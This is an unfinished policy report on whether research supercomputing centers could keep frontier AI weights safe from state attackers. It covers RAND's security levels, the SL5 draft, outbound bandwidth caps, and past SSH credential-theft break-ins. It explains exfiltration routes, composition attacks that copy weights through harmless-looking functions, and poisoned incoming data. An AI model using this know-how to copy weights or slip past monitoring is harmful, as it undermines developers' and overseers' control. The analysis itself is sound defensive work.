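# Whether University and National-Laboratory Computing Centers Can Secure Frontier AI Weights Against State Attackers

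## Research computing centers and the proposal to host frontier weights in them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model predicts text well, and the developer saves them in a file. Frontier weights are those of the most capable models of their time, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep these weights to themselves and sell access to the models' answers, which shuts out scientists who want to study what happens inside a model. A few proposals would therefore give a copy of the weights to a third party, such as a public research service or a government department, and let researchers work on it there.

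A host for frontier weights would need a very large computer, and the public sector already has some. Research computing centers are shared supercomputing facilities at universities and laboratories, where many outside scientists do unclassified work. They have the processors and long experience serving remote users. It is much less clear whether they could stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights.

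### What a thief would take

The file containing a frontier model's weights is small by a supercomputer's standards. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American policy research organization RAND, put frontier models in the terabyte range, based on a 2023 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Models have grown since. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes them as passing beyond trillions of parameters, which suggests a file of perhaps five or ten terabytes, still small enough to fit on one large hard disk.

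RAND considers the weights' size an advantage for the defender because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block. That is reasonable for a company whose servers mostly send out short pieces of text. Size probably helps less at a research computing center, which stores thousands of terabytes and where scientists routinely move large data sets. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, two terabytes take about 27 minutes to transfer.

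Weights are worth stealing because they give the thief a trained model without the expense, data or unpublished methods needed to develop it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture, which may be inferable from the structure of the weights, and needs hardware to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. A thief can also run the model without a company monitoring its use.

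Nobody can take the file back afterwards. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the case as their example of accidental exposure. It is an uncomfortable precedent for any host, since the leak followed from a program of research access. Their study, which the British defence institute RUSI published with support from Google, rates read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft and ordinary querying as a medium one. (Querying carries some risk because an outsider can train an imitation on the answers.)

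### Why researchers want more than answers

Most outside testing of closed models is "black-box", meaning the tester sends a prompt and reads the reply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) still describes this as typical of third-party evaluations. White-box access means access to the weights, the activations (the intermediate values a model computes on the way to an answer) or the gradients, which show how the output would change if some internal number changed.

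*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what testers can do with access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. With gradients, they can search systematically for inputs that make the model misbehave, while a black-box tester has to guess. With activations, they can try to trace a behavior to the mechanism that produces it. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use. Black-box results can also mislead, because a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying flaw.

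Their comparison of access levels includes what they call de facto white-box access, which falls between black-box and full white-box access. Researchers can run any process on the model indirectly, but they cannot copy the parameters. This supports every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning technique that full access supports. Researchers therefore don't need their own copy of the weights, as long as somebody holds the weights and runs their experiments on them.

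The developer could provide this access itself. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, propose giving outsiders only the access their research needs, through a controlled interface, so that dangerous capabilities do not spread. The objection is that the developer then decides who gets access, and to what. Hurel and colleagues report wide differences among companies, some of which allow almost no outside access to unreleased models. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post, observed that outside safety groups were relying solely on the companies' goodwill. Another said that people often confuse using a strong model to speed up their own work with studying the model itself, and thought that fine-tuning and access to internals matter much more for study.

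### The proposals for a third-party host

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, has made the most explicit case for a neutral host. He directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs large models and lets researchers inspect and alter their internals remotely. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau 2024) describes a network of such providers, some with technical safeguards for closed models and some that are valuable because they have no stake in the outcome. In this plan, NDIF would be the first neutral host. Part of Bau's argument is that firms that adapt a model to their own business are reluctant to hand their data to a developer who might become a competitor.

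Bau's main protection against theft is a limit on downloads. He argues that legitimate experiments can send back very little data, so a provider can cap total outgoing bandwidth low enough that copying a very large model would take all users together many months or years. For a two-terabyte file to take a full year, everyone's combined downloads must stay under about 63 kilobytes per second. A service built for the purpose might stay under that limit, but a general supercomputer that also serves climate scientists could not unless it isolated the model from the rest of the machine.

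NDIF began with open models, whose weights anyone can download. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) states that the service gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Bau presents the current service as a pilot whose standards could later support safety audits. In a submission on the US AI Action Plan, Bau asked the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Energy and Defense to build dedicated computing for research on model internals.

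A proposal in Congress goes further, because it would compel developers to cooperate. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, covers any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its developer would have to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, the materials needed for a testing program. These may include the weights, code and training data. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day. The bill calls for classified testing and, where feasible, classified assessments by independent third parties. It names no facility, but the Energy Department owns most of the large national laboratories, so a laboratory machine would be the natural place to put the weights.

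*Double Blind Evals* reports a test of a proprietary frontier-class model inside a cryptographically verified enclave, a sealed computing environment that halts if anyone alters its contents. The evaluators kept their questions secret from the developer, and the developer transferred no weights to the evaluators' machines. This shows that there is an alternative to third-party hosting, at least for simpler tests such as this benchmark run. An open-ended study of a model's internals would require far more of the setup.

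### How a job runs on a supercomputer

A supercomputer is many ordinary computers on a very fast network. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), guide SP 800-223 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such a system into four zones: access, management, high-performance computing and data storage. If a doctoral student submits a job to record a hosted model's activations on ten thousand prompts, the job passes through all four zones.

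She starts at her laptop with SSH (Secure Shell), the standard program for logging in to a remote machine over an encrypted connection. She can use a password, but typing it for every file transfer is tedious, so many users create a pair of keys instead. The public key goes on each machine she wants to log in to, and the private key, which proves her identity, stays in a file on her laptop. The program that makes the keys asks for a passphrase to protect the private key but accepts a blank one. The center sees only the public key, so it can't check whether the private key has a passphrase or even which computer it is on (Davenport, 2026, *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*). SSH also stores files alongside the keys that list the other systems she uses and how to reach them, so anyone who breaks into her account learns which other centers she uses and gets the keys to log in to them.

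She connects to a login node in the access zone, the only zone that faces outside networks. Other users share this node and can see the commands she types and the jobs she submits. Guo and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication here, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The zone also has data transfer nodes for moving files in and out, often without a conventional pass-through firewall because it would slow the traffic.

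A user submits a job from the login node to the scheduler, a program such as Slurm that decides where and when each job runs. The scheduler belongs to the management zone, along with the servers that configure and monitor the whole system. Ordinary users can send it requests but cannot log in to its machines. The scheduler acts on their behalf with high privileges, so an intruder who takes it over can use those privileges too.

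The scheduler then assigns her some compute nodes in the high-performance computing zone. A system may have a handful of these or tens of thousands. A trillion-parameter model needs several because no single node has enough graphics memory to hold it. The nodes run her own code and probably a good deal of other people's, since scientific programs rely on open-source libraries. Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining package with 150 dependencies. For speed, nodes often read each other's memory directly, which can bypass the protections enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system. On some systems, an intruder who gains root (full administrator rights) on one compute node in effect has root on all of them.

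The weights would sit in the data storage zone, on a parallel file system that every compute node can read at high speed. The operating systems of the connected nodes enforce the file permissions. According to the guide, a rogue machine that attached itself to the file system would therefore control all the data on it. When the job ends, the student's results are in the same storage, and she retrieves them through a transfer node.

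The security practices of research computing centers suit a setting where hundreds of people run their own programs on shared data. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) instead confines weights to "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that run only authorized software.

### Three kinds of facility

An open academic center belongs to one or more universities. Davenport's 2020 description of one such system, the University of Bath's Balena, gives it 400 users, 200 of them students, and about 3,000 processor cores that cost £1.2 million. The staff he names as working on the machine itself are a manager, a system administrator and a research software engineer. The IT security manager was responsible for the whole university and its 25,000 computer users. One of Davenport's rules was to keep sensitive data off the system.

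Balena was far too small for a frontier model. Britain then had around 40 university machines of its class, about six regional machines, and a national machine in Edinburgh, ARCHER, which had 120,000 cores and cost £43 million. A realistic academic host would be a machine at the top of that range or a newer AI system such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. The tiers are only partly separate, however, because users start on the small machines, move to larger ones, and keep accounts on as many as they can.

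For a student user, the unclassified side of a national laboratory is similar to a university center. Laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Los Alamos have guarded sites and professional security staff, and some design nuclear weapons, but their open-science machines serve outside scientists over the internet. Specialists from Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and three universities helped write the NIST guide, and its four zones describe both kinds of center.

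A national laboratory's classified systems are secured differently from its unclassified ones, even when they are in neighboring buildings. A classified system has no connection to the public internet, and its users hold security clearances. NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve. The best-known case of a developer's weights on a classified system is Venado at Los Alamos, to which OpenAI has supplied a model. A proposal to host weights at a national laboratory can therefore refer to either kind of system, and people who make the proposal do not always specify which.

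### Secure against whom, for how long, and compared with what

This section considers state attackers, meaning intelligence or military services, or groups working for them, that can combine hacking with recruited insiders, supply-chain tampering and physical entry. RAND's five security levels range from protection against amateurs (SL1) to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5), and a center that keeps out criminals may still be far below the upper levels. Insiders include the center's employees and visiting researchers, a term used here for anyone else the center gives an account or a desk.

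A center would have to protect the weights for as long as they are worth stealing, which may be longer than the research project lasts. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model, guarding particular copies of it has no value. Until then, every copy needs protection, including forgotten ones. Research centers keep some project storage for years and archives for decades, so a host would need to know exactly where the weights had been.

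The alternative to hosting is to leave the weights only at the developer, which is not perfectly safe either. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, judge that AI companies face threats from nation-states that no single company can address alone. Let p be the chance that a state steals the weights from the developer over some period, and q the chance that it steals them from the host. If the two are independent, the chance that the weights are stolen from at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), so hosting adds q(1 − p) to the developer-only risk of p.

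As an illustration, if a developer and a host each have a 10% risk of theft, the combined risk is 19%. If the host's risk is 50% instead, the combined risk rises to 55%. If the developer's own risk were 90%, the same weak host would add only five points. Even a good host therefore adds some risk, and a weak host adds the most where the developer's own security is strong. These figures assume that the two risks are independent, which is generous to weak hosts, because a state service that wants the file will put its effort into whichever holder looks easier, raising the risk at a host with weaker defenses.

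## What protection against a state attacker requires

A state trying to steal a model's weights can choose both its target and its method. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It lists 38 "attack vectors", distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are conventional hacking: running unauthorized code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. A fifth is AI-specific methods, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The remaining four are eavesdropping on cables or on the signals equipment gives off, entering the building, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people.

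Most of these methods have been used in real attacks. Thieves stole the financial details of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target after getting into its network through the heating and cooling system. Attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank. A USB cable that gives an outsider full control of a device costs $180. The experts also scored how feasible each of the 38 methods was for attackers of different strength, and by those scores eight are likely feasible only for states. They mostly agreed about hacking but disagreed widely about the other methods, for which there is little public evidence. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

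RAND concludes that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A center with excellent network security is still open to theft if its cooling contractor is careless.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND defines each security level, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker it should stop. It calls these classes "operational capacities" and numbers them OC1 to OC5 to match. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse these definitions, which describe an operation by its people, time and budget.

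| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with mixed skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover |
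| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The last two rows both cover state attackers, the first for standard operations and the second for top-priority ones. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A host that holds one interesting model among many might face only a standard operation, while a host with the most capable model in the world should probably expect more. The SL5 definition is also worded more cautiously. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones.

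RAND lists security measures for each level, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The lists are benchmarks drawn from expert opinion, so a facility could implement every measure and still be vulnerable, but they give a fair idea of how much work each level requires.

At SL3, weights are stored in a few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines. Nobody, including authorized staff, can read the file directly. RAND suggests three ways to work with the model instead. Users can call a small set of functions that the security team has judged hard to abuse, such as text in and text out. They can run any code on a machine whose total output is kept very small, for example below 1% of the weights' size per year. Or they can work freely on an isolated network, in a room where no electronic device enters or leaves. RAND would give no more than 50 people direct access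 on the isolated network and no more than 20 people the ability to copy the weights.

RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research meets none of the three alternatives in these rules, because it gives full access to the weights. To reach SL3, a host would therefore have to change how its researchers work.

SL3 also calls for two independent layers of defense, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. The security team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the organization's headcount, whichever is larger. The level includes NIST SP 800-171, the federal rules for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified government information.

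SL4 assumes an attacker who holds many "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the vendor, so software alone no longer counts as a barrier. Specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary code handles every connection between the weights and the outside, and physical limits cap total output at around 5% of the weights' size per year. Confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data sealed off from the rest of the machine and runs only approved code, protects the weights while the model is running. SL4 also raises the number of independent security layers to four and the size of the security team to about 100, including at least ten people with hands-on experience of state-level attackers. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail the software review at this level because they depend on so much outside code.

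RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5) requires research to take place on a completely isolated network with armed guards, where nobody works alone and staff inspect every device about once a week. It also requires eight independent layers of security and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the network per month in any form, including disks and paper. For models in everyday use, RAND proposed a sealed device that stores the weights and permits only inference and fine-tuning, but it knew of no existing version. In 2024, RAND stated that SL5 was not yet achievable.

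The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about basic matters, including whether the weights can be secure at all unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens.

### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's top security level into written requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project with more than 50 participants from AI companies, government, data centers and chip providers. The task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft numbered 0.1 and dated March 2026, adopts RAND's strongest attacker, about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft is written mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. It therefore also covers sabotage and the theft of research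 methods, so a host concerned only about stolen weights could leave out some of the construction rules.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. A control is one numbered safeguard, often with blanks for each organization to fill in. An overlay fills in the blanks and adds guidance for one kind of system. For example, control SC-29 requires an organization to use diverse technologies for components it chooses. The overlay applies this control to the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, and requires at least two in a row from different suppliers.

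The first draft of this overlay covers only the measures that take years to arrange. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's baseline for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. A host that met every requirement in the draft would still have to do most of the ordinary work that a classified system involves.

#### Network

The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It may span several sites joined by encrypted links, but every site, even a small remote office, must meet the same physical security rules. A researcher could not log in from a university desk over the internet, which is how nearly all users reach a research computing center.

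Weight enclaves add another layer of isolation inside this network. All work that touches the weights directly happens there, which in the draft includes training, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (tracing a model's behavior to its internal workings). Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, which rules out interactive coding. Each enclave must fit in a single facility and have no network link to any other enclave. Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted disks.

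#### Rooms and emissions

Everything on the network sits in rooms built to ICD 705, the directive governing Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), where US agencies handle their most closely held intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Alarms require a response within five or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored.

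Computers also give off faint radio signals and disturb their power supply, and a skilled listener can recover information from both. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and its countermeasures. The draft requires radio shielding around the room and conditioned power lines. Inside the enclaves, it also requires shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area must run through hardened, alarmed conduit even when the traffic is encrypted, which is stricter than the normal SCIF rule.

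The draft is looser than government practice in one respect, because it has the organization's own security chief certify the rooms. It lists as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

#### Accelerators

Accelerators are the specialized chips, mostly graphics processors, that run AI models. The draft calls for each one to protect the weights even if an intruder controls the computer it is plugged into. The weights would arrive encrypted, and only the chip would decrypt them. The chip would block the host computer from reading its memory, encrypt everything it sends to other chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. It would also prove its identity and configuration to a remote party before receiving any data.

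Current chips do not do all of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators do not control their own memory isolation, which depends on a protected area in the computer's main processor. Commercial designs also leave physical attacks out of their threat models. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics processors lacked physical protection, so this gap has lasted at least two years.

Chips also lack a defense against "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines approved operations that are each harmless alone. In RAND's example, a function that returns a single weight by its position seems harmless, but anyone who calls it enough times can copy the whole file. The draft mentions two possible defenses: firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or the organization could allow only large, pre-verified blocks of computation. It also leaves open whether either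 would work for interpretability research. Designers must build most of the hardware features into the chip itself, so a center cannot add those features to a supercomputer it already owns.

#### Supply chain

The hardware rules follow NIST's guide to supply chain risk, SP 800-161. An organization keeps an inventory of its suppliers, passes its security terms down to their subcontractors, and examines critical parts for counterfeits and tampering with methods such as X-rays. It also tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Some protections depend on government help, such as the Trusted Foundry program for secure chip manufacture, which private companies can use only when working on a government contract.

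Incoming data is also a supply-chain risk, because a prompt set or a piece of code could carry hidden content meant to subvert the model. The draft therefore requires all outside data to stay in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening. It acknowledges that even the best available screening is insufficient against a sophisticated attacker. This would be a bigger problem for a research host than for most others, because its users bring in new prompts, data sets and programs.

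The drafters set out five tiers of staff vetting but doubt that private vetting is enough without government involvement. They are also unsure whether any long-distance link can be secure against a state, even with several encryptors in a row. They have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

### Capping the outbound link

The draft's last line of defense is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. If an intruder gets past everything else, the file still has to fit through the link:

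time = file size in bits / link speed in bits per second

Transferring a 2-terabyte file out of a computing center takes about 13 minutes at 20 gigabits per second, but about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. A cap on outbound bandwidth therefore slows a theft even when nobody notices it.

A 185-day delay offers less protection than it seems to, because most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. The thief also may not need the full file. Models still perform decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which shrinks a file with 16-bit weights to a quarter of its size. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a subset of these may be useful on its own. RAND therefore advises planning as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size. The table applies that reduction to the same 2-terabyte model.

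| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (2 TB) | Reduced copy (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 19 days |
| 50 GB per month (RAND, SL5) | 40 months | 4 months |
| 5% of file size per year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of file size per year (RAND's SL3 example) | 100 years | 10 years |

For a model of this size, RAND's fixed monthly allowance at SL5 is looser than its percentage limit at SL4. The levels are cumulative, so the SL4 limit would still apply to the network links. That limit is about 25 kilobits per second, a fortieth of the 1-megabit cap. The SL5 draft gives no figure and leaves each organization to set one based on the size of its model and the attacker it expects.

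The cap works only if the outputs that users legitimately need are much smaller than the model, as the draft acknowledges. This is true of text answers but may not be true of research on a model's internals. If a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording all of them for 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each gives 2 terabytes of activations, as much as the weights. David Bau argues that legitimate experiments return little data, which is true of final results but not of raw recordings like these.

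The draft proposes processing data inside the enclave and sending out only summaries. That makes a tight cap on outgoing data workable, but the analysis code must then run next to the weights, so its safety matters more. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits, which some considered incredibly useful and cheap and others considered ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Whether a tight cap is practical for a host depends largely on whether its users can work with only summaries.

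### Where developers themselves stand

A host can have imperfect security and still protect the weights as well as the developer they came from. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on SL4 and some much lower. This is one person's informal judgment from May 2025, and companies may have improved since, but Thiergart works with their security teams.

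Anthropic's own documents point to a similar level. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, a set of protections on the company's own scale that aim in part to prevent the theft of weights. Its 2025 policy required a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers", which in RAND's terms is closer to SL3 than to SL4. The standard also excluded some insiders, at first only highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. A later version widened the exclusion, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes.

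Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026. The old version specified the security measures that each level of model capability would require, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version, 3.4 (2026), has separate sections for the company's own safety roadmap and its recommendations for the whole industry. In his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that ASL-3 protections continue, that they must now cover insiders, and that RAND's SL4 appears in the industry recommendations. SL4 is thus a goal Anthropic sets for all developers together, not a level it says it has reached.

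Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview also disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of capability, but judged that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. More capable models soon followed. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who stole the weights would avoid at least the safeguards that screen users' requests.

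If developers are at about SL3, neither they nor a host at the same level can count on stopping a state. A host at SL1 or SL2 would be an easier target for a state than the developer, and would also be open to criminals whom the developer would have kept out. If developers later reach SL4 while hosts stay where they are, a deposit of weights that looks tolerable today will become the weak point.

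### Whether anyone can withstand a top-priority operation

Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Others thought the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker, and this disagreement shows how little anyone can test these claims. RAND expected that a full SL5 system would need help from the national security community. Anthropic appears to agree, since *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary of its 2026 announcement, cites RAND's finding as one reason a company may be unable to meet the higher levels alone.

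The pessimists have a good argument about cost. A state has already paid for its zero-days, intercepted cables and trained agents, and can reuse them on the next target. RAND points out that one more attack therefore costs far less than building the capability from scratch. Ordinary security spending may barely raise that cost.

Thiergart concedes that reaching SL5 is very hard and says the effort began about three years late. The reply is that defenders can still make theft much harder. This argument is most convincing for measures that force the attacker to do something new and risky for each target. An air gap may require the attacker to get a person inside the building, where guards can catch them. A tight bandwidth cap forces the attacker to stay hidden for months or years while copying out the weights. A state will accept such risks and delays for only a few targets. Even if nothing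 stops its top-priority operations, SL4 defenses could still defeat the hundred or more standard operations it can run each year, and an attempt to steal a host's weights may well be one of those.

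## Break-ins at academic supercomputing centers, 2003 to 2020

Intruders have broken into research computing centers many times, twice in waves that hit a large number of centers at once. Investigators traced the first wave, from 2003 to 2005, to a Swedish teenager. The second came to light in May 2020 and took machines offline in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In both waves, the intruders used stolen logins to move from one center to the next.

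### The Stakkato intrusions

An intruder who called himself Stakkato got into more than a thousand sites between August 2003 and March 2005, according to *FBI Major Case 216* (Ricker, Barlow and Adams, 2008). The sites included universities, companies, federal research laboratories and military sites in the United States and Europe. The public first heard of the attacks in April 2004, when several laboratories on the TeraGrid, a fast network joining 11 American supercomputing sites, admitted break-ins. The network included university centers and the unclassified side of national laboratories such as Argonne and Oak Ridge, and many scientists had accounts at several sites.

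Stakkato usually entered a center as an ordinary user, with a password he had stolen elsewhere. He then looked for a machine with a known but unpatched flaw and used the flaw to become an administrator. With those rights he replaced the center's SSH program with a copy that recorded users' passwords. One copy often served tens or hundreds of users, as Markoff and Bergman reported in *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators* (2005). Whenever one of those users logged in to another center, Stakkato gained a way into that center too.

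In *Unique Challenges for Incident Response in a Grid Environment* (2007), Barlow and Sharma, security specialists at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, give three reasons for the intruder's success. Sites generally trusted their users and were slow to fix flaws that only someone already logged in could exploit, and the intruder made good use of accounts that worked at more than one site.

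The San Diego Supercomputer Center had better security than most, but in the spring of 2004 an intruder took full control of eight of its several hundred machines. Singer's *Tempting Fate* describes the break-in. The intruder got in with a password stolen at a partner site and became administrator on a workstation. Staff had installed the fix for the flaw he used but had not restarted the machine, so the fix had no effect. Over the next few days they found the same mistake on other machines, each time after he had exploited it. When a spokesman told the press that he had reached only outlying systems, he took over the login node of a supercomputer, quoted the article to everyone logged in, and shut the machine down.

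Another theft at San Diego is more relevant to weights because nobody there noticed it. Some weeks after the cleanup, a different university told Singer that it had found what looked like a copy of his email inbox. A wrong setting on a file server had let the intruder read and change other people's files without administrator rights. He erased some users' files before the staff could correct the setting, and the center disconnected itself from the internet. If he had copied a set of weights instead of the inbox, San Diego would have learned of the theft only after the copy was elsewhere.

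Issuing new passwords did not always keep intruders out. On 16 June 2004 the Swedish National Supercomputer Centre in Linköping disabled every account on its systems, as Nixon told users in *Security breach* (2004). An intruder had stolen passwords from people who logged in from compromised computers at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. The center sent out new passwords on paper. Six days later the intruder got back in with one of the new passwords, which he had also stolen (Nixon 2004, *Yet another intrusion*), and the center disconnected from all other networks. Its systems were out of service for several weeks, according to the National Supercomputer Centre (2006).

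### The Cisco theft and the arrest

In May 2004 Stakkato stole source code from Cisco, whose routers direct much of the internet's traffic. Security staff from the supercomputing laboratories were watching him and saw him capture passwords to Cisco's computers, which a legitimate user had typed on a compromised machine outside the company. They warned Cisco, but he copied the code before the company could respond. Part of the code soon appeared on a Russian website.

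It is harder to establish what he took from military sites. He boasted of stealing F-18 fighter blueprints from a naval air station in Maryland, but Markoff and Bergman quote a Navy spokesman who said any attempted breach there was too minor to generate a report. The White Sands Missile Range confirmed an intrusion but said he obtained only weather forecasts.

The FBI and the Departments of Energy and Defense at first seriously considered whether a foreign state was behind the attacks. The investigation involved 50 federal agents at its peak. NCSA staff traced the chain of compromised machines by hand through several American sites, then through France and Croatia, to a 16-year-old in Uppsala. McLaughlin reports that the evidence that convicted him came from pictures of his computer screen, which he had posted online because his girlfriend had designed the desktop patterns. Open windows in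 the pictures showed him using a machine he had no right to use.

A Swedish court convicted him of six intrusions. He received a suspended sentence because of his age and had to pay roughly €20,000 in damages, according to Nixon (2013), in *Our Current Threat Environment*. American prosecutors indicted him in 2009 over alleged attacks on Cisco and two NASA sites, including NASA's supercomputing division. *Swede Charged in Alleged Attacks on NASA, Cisco* (2009) reports that he had denied these attacks. Sweden agreed in 2010 to take over the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kingdom of Sweden Accepts Request for Transfer of Prosecution* (2010).

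### How far one stolen account could lead

To estimate how far an intruder might spread, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked volunteers and administrators to submit the lists that SSH keeps of the machines each user has connected to. They had found more than 8,000 unique addresses on 92 systems when eWeek reported their early results in *Researchers Reveal Holes in Grid* (2005). The final study, *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting* by Schechter, Jung and colleagues, covers 173 machines and 12,035 addresses.

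The 5% of users with the longest lists accounted for most of the exposure, together holding more than 75% of all the addresses. They are probably the experienced scientists a supercomputing center most wants as users. Of the 447 private keys examined in the study, 61.7% had no passphrase, so anyone who copied one of those could use it immediately.

From a typical machine in the sample, an intruder following the lists could reach more than a hundred others in two steps and thousands in three. These figures are upper limits, because they assume he can break into every machine he finds, and some listed addresses may belong to accounts that have since closed. The lists still spared him most of the searching. Schechter and colleagues estimate that without them, someone with a login valid on 1,000 remote machines would need more than two million random attempts to find the first one.

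The developers of OpenSSH, the most common version of the program, adopted the study's main remedy, which is to store the addresses in scrambled form. This makes an attacker's next target harder to find, but a stolen password still works on it.

The break-ins continued. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over at least three machines of the University of Oslo's Titan supercomputer over three weeks and replaced its SSH program. Nixon traced the stolen account to a European astrophysics institute, where many machines were also compromised, and eventually found three or four large astrophysics sites in the same state. Police caught a Dutch 16-year-old over another set of intrusions that winter, which spanned Poland, Norway, the Netherlands, Germany, Korea and Japan and also hit the Dutch telecom company KPN.

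By 2013 Nixon attributed 90% of incidents among European research computing sites to stolen or weak SSH logins. Once logged in, intruders almost always gained administrator access through flaws that already had fixes. He concluded that the main threat was a teenager using methods from the previous decade. He included nation-states in his list of attackers, but put a question mark beside them.

### May 2020

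On Monday 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh shut down ARCHER, Britain's national academic supercomputer, after finding intruders on its login nodes. By Wednesday its operators were telling users to change their passwords and SSH keys, and a notice quoted by Duo described "a major issue across the academic community". The Jülich research center in western Germany shut down three systems. The Leibniz computing center near Munich disconnected a cluster from the internet, and the Technical University of Dresden shut down its Taurus machine, as TechRadar reported in *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. As many as nine German supercomputers may have been affected, according to a count that WeLiveSecurity (2020) repeats. The Swiss national center also found malicious activity and closed its systems to outside users. Some of the machines had been used for Covid-19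 research.

RWTH Aachen's *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) reported that, as far as the university knew, its supercomputer was unaffected by the attacks.

#### Two weeks at Bath

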